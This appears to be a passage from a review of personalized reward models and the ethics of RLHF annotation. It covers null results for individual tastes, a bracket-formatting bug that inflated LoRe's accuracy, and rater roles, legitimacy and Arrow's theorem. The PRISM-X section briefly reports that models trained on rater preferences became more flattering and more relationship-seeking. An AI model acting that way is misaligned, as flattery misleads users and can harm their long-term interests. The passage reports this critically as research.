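Eldagla and colleagues ran the most informative test on real raters. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, is the variant of LoRe that splits each person's weights on the shared reward functions into a population average and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves an ordinary pooled model, so the change in accuracy measures how much the deviations contribute.

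The first test of the method used English-language comparisons by 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Skywork-Reward, the public reward model used as the starting point, correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. All of the gain came from the shared part, which learned what these raters had in common and raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs.

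The result on PRISM was similar. For 1,029 of its participants, the shared part raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, and the personal deviations gave no reliable gain. The pooled model that Raj trained on PRISM was about as accurate (64.0%) on people whose ratings were not in its training data.

A null result could also mean that the method is bad at finding personal tastes. Each person's fitted reward function ended up very similar to the shared one, so the model's penalty on large deviations might have erased real tastes. Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and also tried removing it, but the deviations still didn't help. They also didn't help for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

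In another check, the researchers fitted the shared part to 140 people and adapted it to 60 others. Adapting it did not improve predictions. The shared part alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices, compared with 65.4% after learning from five of a person's comparisons and 66.1% after learning from 50.

They also tested the method on 60 personas they had created with known tastes. Each persona liked some of ten qualities in an answer and disliked others. The reward function fitted to a persona predicted its choices about 40 points better than one fitted to another persona. For real people in both datasets, this advantage was about zero. The researchers then planted two opposed tastes in PRISM's real data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person, so that much data per person is enough to reveal a strong taste.

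These controls are much easier than the real task. The personas always choose consistently, because the researchers dropped every pair on which a persona was nearly indifferent. The tastes planted in PRISM were also very strong. The model represents each answer as a point in 4,096 dimensions, so two real answers typically differ along a randomly chosen direction by only about 1/64 of the distance between them. The weakest planted difference was half the typical distance between two answers, or about 32 times the typical difference along a random direction.

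Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker preferences, or preferences in a form their model can't capture, could remain in the data. A rough calculation shows how weak they would have to be. Suppose a score explains a share s of the variation in how strongly people lean toward one answer or the other. If everything follows a normal distribution, the score's accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

The shared part's accuracy of 67% corresponds to an s of 0.26. A model that knew personal tastes perfectly would be right 70.5% of the time if those tastes explained another 0.10, and 68.8% if they explained another 0.05. A model that had to learn them from a couple of hundred choices would gain less. The experiment is good evidence against strong tastes that apply across many prompts, but it could have missed weak ones. It also provides little evidence about differences between countries, because it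 used only English-language comparisons from Community Alignment.

### The error behind LoRe's earlier results

LoRe had seemed to predict individual choices much better than this, but Eldagla and colleagues found an error in its released code. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred answer from the missing brackets alone. The held-out data contained the same clue, so testing on it didn't expose the problem.

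Correcting the formatting reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the base reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues say private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates the formatting error affected the published figures.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate than the base reward model. The idea of shared reward functions may still be sound, because LoRe nearly matched the base model with only one function and got worse when more functions gave it more capacity to memorize. Later work that reused the released code would need checking for the same error.

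### Other tests on real people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people to judge models trained on their own earlier ratings. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the original survey. Each participant talked with four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which:

- the standard model
- a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings
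- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a code for each person
- a model that received a description of the person in its prompt

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personal codes gave only a marginal gain over pooled training. Some people's tastes may have changed in two years, which would hurt the personal codes more than the pooled model. Training on PRISM also made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in a short test, but the traits may not be good for them in the long run.

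Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgments they agreed with real people far less than people agreed with themselves. A simulation like this could help a developer choose between models, but it is a poor test of whether a model has learned one person's taste.

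Some studies from 2026 do report gains. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, sorted them into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, against 52.1% for a pooled model. All three are close to chance, and a gain of about one point from a single split of the data could easily be luck.

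Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep LoRe's weighted combination of reward functions but treat each person as a separate learning task. They train the starting weights so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt them, and they give more influence to people whose choices are hard to predict. They report that their method consistently outperforms the alternatives they tested. A better test of whether modeling raters helps is a comparison with a pooled model that has the same data and the same safeguards against memorizing it. Beating other personalized methods isn't enough, since LoRe lost to a reward model with no personal part.

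PersonaJudge is better evidence that an AI judge can use a person's individual taste, because its judge did better with that person's own examples than with someone else's. But the best version of the judge also used spoken explanations, which contain information that a list of choices does not.

### Changing who supplies the ratings

Models can also behave differently depending on which group rated their training data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers were about gender and came from a model without safety training. The researchers had told the model to write some of them as an empathetic person or as someone who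 believes in patriarchy, so the answers probably varied more than an ordinary chatbot's would.

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues describe the difference as 18%, but that is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving an answer one of the higher toxicity ratings, a man with otherwise the same profile would have about a 45% chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from one group at a time and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

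All three differences were statistically significant, but the test may overstate how certain they are. For each comparison, all seven models learned from the same two groups of raters, so anything unusual about one group could shift all seven in the same direction. Training on two randomly chosen groups would show how large a difference can arise by chance. The scores also come from a single AI judge, so they don't show whether women, for example, would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

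These effects are compatible with the null result for individuals, because a clear difference between group averages can be too small to help predict any one member's choices.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity relative to the same models before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
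| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it leaves one number per answer and no record of who disagreed. The benefit seems to come from preserving the overall strength of opinion, which a pooled model can do.

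The weaker results have simpler explanations too. Each answer had about three raters, who could easily choose three different options on a five-point scale. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so majority voting was often the same as picking one rater. Raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so requiring unanimity left very little data. The unanimity result therefore mixes the effect of removing disagreement with the effect of training on fewer examples.

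### When the user's criteria are known

To personalize its scores, a reward model has to work out what someone wants and then judge answers by it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers test these steps separately. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of about five things a particular user wanted from the answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

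The most accurate general model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time without the criteria, depending on the subject, and 98% to 99% of the time with the criteria and the user's history.

This gap shows that a general model can apply personal criteria once it has them. The gap probably exaggerates how much knowing the criteria would help with real choices, because Gemini wrote the answers to meet or avoid those same criteria and the users never chose between them. The score without the criteria is also hard to interpret. Annotators found the intended answers 0.4 to 0.7 points more helpful on average, and a simple classifier that saw only function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the intended answer up to 65% of the time.

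Inferring the criteria was harder. Giving general reward models a user's raw history made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria, which restored the lost accuracy and often raised it further, but a large gap remained. Developers may therefore do better to ask users what they want than to infer it from past behavior.

### Explaining the null result

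The personal deviations may have failed to help because the answers were too alike. This is plausible for PRISM, which told its models to keep answers under 50 words. That limited differences in length, and raters often disagree over length. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people also chose between two answers from the same model. But the explanation fits Community Alignment poorly, because the deviations didn't help there either, even though a model was prompted to write answers with diverse values.

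The form of the model may also be wrong. In Reward Basis Decomposition, a person's preference for a quality is the same for every prompt, so the model would be a poor fit for someone who wants a short answer about gifts and a long one about an illness. Surveys have found that many differences between raters appear only with certain texts. The PRISM-X personal codes were more flexible, because a language model can use the same code differently for different prompts, but they gained little. A more flexible model needs more data from each person, though, so these results don't rule out tastes that depend on the subject.

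Noise affects the personal part much more than the shared part, because the shared part can average out the mistakes of 200 people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about how well answers suited a particular user, and that reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. Moderate agreement could come from carelessness or from real differences in taste. In PRISM-X, people were consistent enough with themselves to far outperform their simulated counterparts, so their choices were not pure noise. But someone can be consistent about one conversation without having a taste that carries over to the next.

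The best explanation seems to be that raters' lasting differences in taste are weak and their choices are noisy. This would fit the surveys, in which a rater's profile explained little of the variation in ratings. It is also compatible with the strong evidence that raters differ in severity, because severity cancels out in comparisons.

Eldagla and colleagues found another sign that raters share tastes when they randomly split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves. A reward function learned from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, almost as well as the one learned from that other half (67.2%). But this test would miss a minority with different tastes if its members were spread evenly across both halves.

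Repeated comparisons by the same people would help separate weak tastes from noise. If people showed little lasting disagreement with each other, there would be little personal taste for any model to learn. If they showed a lot, current models would be failing to capture some of it.

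## When a single standard is justified

Repeated comparisons can show whether a disagreement between raters lasts, but not whether it should affect how a model answers. A developer should overrule a third of raters if they consistently prefer an answer with the wrong drug dose, but it is much less clear that the developer may overrule a third who consistently dislike how a chatbot discusses abortion.

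In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether a single standard is justified depends on the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as members of the public. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of handling disagreement.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Should raters agree? | What to record |
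|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Yes, with the designers | One verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes, if they are tracking the fact | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not necessarily | The share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Not necessarily | Depends on which voting rule is fair |

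### One prompt for each role

Suppose a user asks how a mortgage works, and the developer's style guide calls for a neutral tone. One answer begins with the explanation, while the other begins with "Great question!" and a row of emojis. In the extension role, raters who pick the second answer have made a mistake, because they missed the rule or put their own taste ahead of it. Using a single evaluator that applies the guide correctly therefore loses nothing the designers wanted.

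Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT in this role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for the contractor jobs partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. Agreement among those contractors is therefore weak evidence of what the public would prefer. A developer that wants to know which tone customers like needs to ask customers, and any disagreement among them is part of the answer.

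Suppose the user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. The usual limit is 4 grams, so raters who prefer an answer of 6 grams are wrong, however many there are. More raters help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. When five independent raters each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only 32% of the time. One pharmacist, or one AI judge with a reliable reference, would do better. The main drawback of relying on one evaluator is that its mistakes may go unnoticed. A developer can reduce this risk by having a second expert check a sample of the evaluator's judgments.

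A dissenting rater may still know something the evaluator doesn't. For example, a rater with liver disease might object that the answer doesn't warn people with the condition that their limit could be lower. If the objection is correct, the developer should act on it even if only one rater in a hundred raises it. This is why Coyne recommends a wide range of raters for judgments about harm, rather than a panel that mirrors the population.

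When the question is about people's opinions, such as whether they find a song lyric offensive, the developer needs to measure how much they disagree. If 30% of people find the lyric offensive, a single evaluator is good enough only if it can report that percentage.

A user might also ask whether their country should bring back the death penalty. The chatbot could argue for a side, present both sides or decline to answer. People disagree about which it should do, and expertise would not settle the matter. In the authority role, raters' choices count because the raters represent the public and the developer has agreed to follow their decision. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A lone contractor doesn't have that authority, and neither does an AI judge, even one that predicts the group's vote perfectly.

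Once a group has decided on a standard, a single AI evaluator could apply it to new cases. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public helped choose written principles through an online deliberation platform, and researchers then trained a language model to follow them.

Whether the losing side should accept a majority decision depends partly on who keeps losing. Suppose a panel votes on 20 questions and splits 60 to 40 each time. If each question divides people differently, the average member is on the winning side 12 times. If every question divides them the same way, 40% of members never win. A developer can't distinguish these cases without knowing which votes came from the same person.

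### The case for one evaluator

Two people who ask the same medical question should get equally accurate answers, whatever people like them tend to believe. If members of one group rate answers highly for saying that vaccines are dangerous, a reward model that learned each group's preferences could reward giving them that answer. Under the approach described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model may adjust its tone to cues in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness only on explicit instruction.

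People can also inspect a written standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, notes that clear rules make behavior more predictable, violations easier to spot and manipulation harder. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) adds that publishing such a document lets the public tell intended behavior from a fault. A reward model fitted to thousands of anonymous choices has no such text. But these benefits support using one published standard rather than one judge, since many human raters could apply the same rules. Even when a rule is public, an AI judge's reading of it can be hard to inspect. Anthropic relies mostly on judgment rather than strict rules, because rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

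Raters' preferences can also include prejudice. Suppose a landlord asks for help with a rental advertisement, and some raters prefer a version that discourages immigrants from applying. These raters may be careful and consistent, so a method that filters out noise would keep their ratings, and one that protects small groups could even give them extra weight. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that preferences are evidence about how a system should behave but not the final standard, and that developers need a way to distinguish legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. They can do this with a rule against discrimination, but not by modeling the raters more accurately. Careless raters are a weaker reason to use one evaluator, because developers can identify many of them by repeating questions, without excluding people for unusual views.

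Fixed limits on harm protect people who take no part in the conversation or the ratings. Suppose a detailed answer about a pathogen would satisfy 999,999 curious users and help one start an outbreak. Raters comparing answers for helpfulness might well choose the detailed one. Askell and colleagues argue that a model should refuse some requests even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. Their "hard constraints", such as never giving serious help to someone making weapons capable of mass casualties, rule out an answer before the model weighs anything else. They accept that such limits will occasionally be wrong because they want the limits to be reliable.

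These are good reasons for shared rules on facts, discrimination and severe harm, but not for giving everyone answers of the same length.

### Replies to the case for one evaluator

A developer can publish a rule and apply it consistently without having the right to make it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls publication, stability and consistent application "thin" legality. "Thick" legality also requires the public to take part in writing the rules. The paper's principles for legitimacy include accessible ways to bring a challenge, impartial review and effective remedies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes choices about AI without political accountability. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests drawing standards from law, because public institutions have already used it to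 settle many conflicts between values. Law would help set a standard on discrimination, but laws differ between countries and rarely determine how a chatbot should discuss the death penalty.

A single judge also has to favor some values over others. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their aims are "not fully neutral" across ethical and philosophical positions. A more capable judge would still have this problem because, as OpenAI points out, intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. Even a balanced answer reflects a choice, since someone who regards executions as murder may not consider it neutral to give both sides of the death penalty debate equal space. *Justice After Identity* also warns that one moderate answer can hide several groups with incompatible values.

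A single judge's mistakes also affect everyone. If one rater in 20 marks down answers written in a regional dialect, the bias affects about 5% of the ratings, and the other raters mostly outvote that rater. If the only judge has the same bias, it affects every rating. Askell and colleagues recognize a similar danger in deployed models, whose errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. But a developer who discovers the bias has only one judge to fix.

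Consistency can be unfair when there isn't enough of something for everyone. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If every employer used the same AI judge, they would all reject an applicant just below its cutoff. A lottery among nearly equal applicants would give each a chance. This is a good objection to using one judge for hiring, but not for setting drug doses, because every patient can get the correct dose.

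### Choosing among fairness conditions

If the public should decide a question, someone still has to choose how to combine its votes. Suppose three equally large groups rank the ways of handling the death penalty question as follows:

- argue a side, present both sides, decline
- present both sides, decline, argue a side
- decline, argue a side, present both sides

Two-thirds of people prefer arguing a side to presenting both sides, two-thirds prefer presenting both sides to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to arguing a side. Whichever option the developer picks, a majority prefers another one.

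The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that changing the voting rule can't solve every problem of this kind. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) states the theorem for rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
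- If everyone prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves the theorem by showing that any method meeting all four conditions must sometimes produce a cycle like the one above.

Using a fixed AI judge doesn't avoid the theorem. A judge that ranks answers the same way regardless of what people prefer breaks the second condition, because it can put A above B when everyone prefers B. If the standard is one designer's own ranking, that designer's preferences always prevail. This breaks the fourth condition, but it is intended in the extension role.

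Common voting rules also give up different conditions. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, but B has the higher Borda count because it wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and A wins six. A would win the Borda count if C, which every rater places below B, were removed. Choosing A follows the majority but gives two of the five raters the answer they like least. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favors broad acceptability over a narrower majority's support. A pooled reward model tends to favor the same answer as Borda count, even if its developer never meant to adopt a voting rule.

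*Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes one solution, which is to assume that people's preferences follow a certain pattern. For example, if each person has an ideal answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it, no other length can beat the median person's ideal in a majority vote. Preferences about political answers may not follow such a simple pattern.

Another option is a lottery. For the three groups above, what Halpern and colleagues call a maximal lottery would choose each option a third of the time. This treats the groups symmetrically, but two users who ask the same question could get different answers. Considering how much people care also avoids Arrow's theorem, but it requires comparing utility between people.

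An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, caution that results like Arrow's don't settle how to train language models, which can produce an enormous range of answers and change as developers collect data. They still take Arrow's theorem as a warning that no rule will meet every demand, and they list as an open problem who should choose among the demands. That choice matters most when raters have authority. For the paracetamol question, the best rule is the one most likely to find the correct dose.

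### Splitting the ratings

Coyne recommends that developers split ratings into separate dimensions and treat each according to its proper role. An answer about the death penalty might contain crime statistics, potentially offensive wording, an argument for one side and a particular tone. Developers need evidence about the facts to judge the statistics, and evidence about a community's views to judge the wording. The decision to take a side should rest on public authority, and the tone should follow the designers' judgment. If raters only choose the better answer overall, a developer can't tell whether they noticed a false statistic or preferred the tone.

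Separate questions should at least make disagreements easier to interpret. The business experts in EuroExec agreed more closely on specific checklists than on general qualities. Gabriel (2025) also argues in *A Matter of Principle?* that telling an AI system to be "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when a decision involves several parties. But greater agreement on narrower questions doesn't show that the developer assigned those questions to the right roles.

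One of Coyne's examples shows how difficult that can be. Coyne lets public authority decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne's reason is that refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This seems to give the public too much power, since a representative panel could vote to withhold a fact from everyone. It would be better to split the question further, treating the winner as a fact and letting a panel decide whether the chatbot should offer opinions about the candidates. But drawing that line already limits what the panel may decide.

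The developer must also combine the separate scores. Suppose answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for tone, while answer B scores 7 and 9. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, B wins by 7.6 to 7.5. If it counts for 80%, A wins by 8.0 to 7.4. For medical answers, it would be sensible to require a minimum level of accuracy before considering tone, but someone would have to set that minimum. Coyne leaves the weights open and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle conflicts between values, a useful question that still requires someone to decide who answers it.

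### Who assigns the roles

In practice, the developer assigns the roles and has an interest in the result. Coyne gives designers considerable freedom over style, partly because they own the product, so a company can keep control of a question by calling it a matter of style. For example, it could treat flattery as tone, even though whether flattery harms users is a question of fact.

OpenAI's Model Spec survey shows how a company can consult the public and still keep control. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. It did not check the final proposals with participants, and said it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but did not exercise authority, because OpenAI had not agreed to follow their decisions.

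OpenAI disclosed these limits. If a company presented such a survey as a public decision, it would appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control. Coyne compares this risk to what Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering". Companies also have a good reason to keep some decisions. When designers openly set the standard, it is clear who is responsible if it causes harm.

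An outside body could make the decisions that companies should not make alone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI laboratories and national governments, to influence how fast AI develops. A similar assembly could decide how chatbots should handle contested political questions. It would need the power to challenge how a developer classifies a question, because the developer could otherwise keep a question from the assembly by calling it a matter of style.
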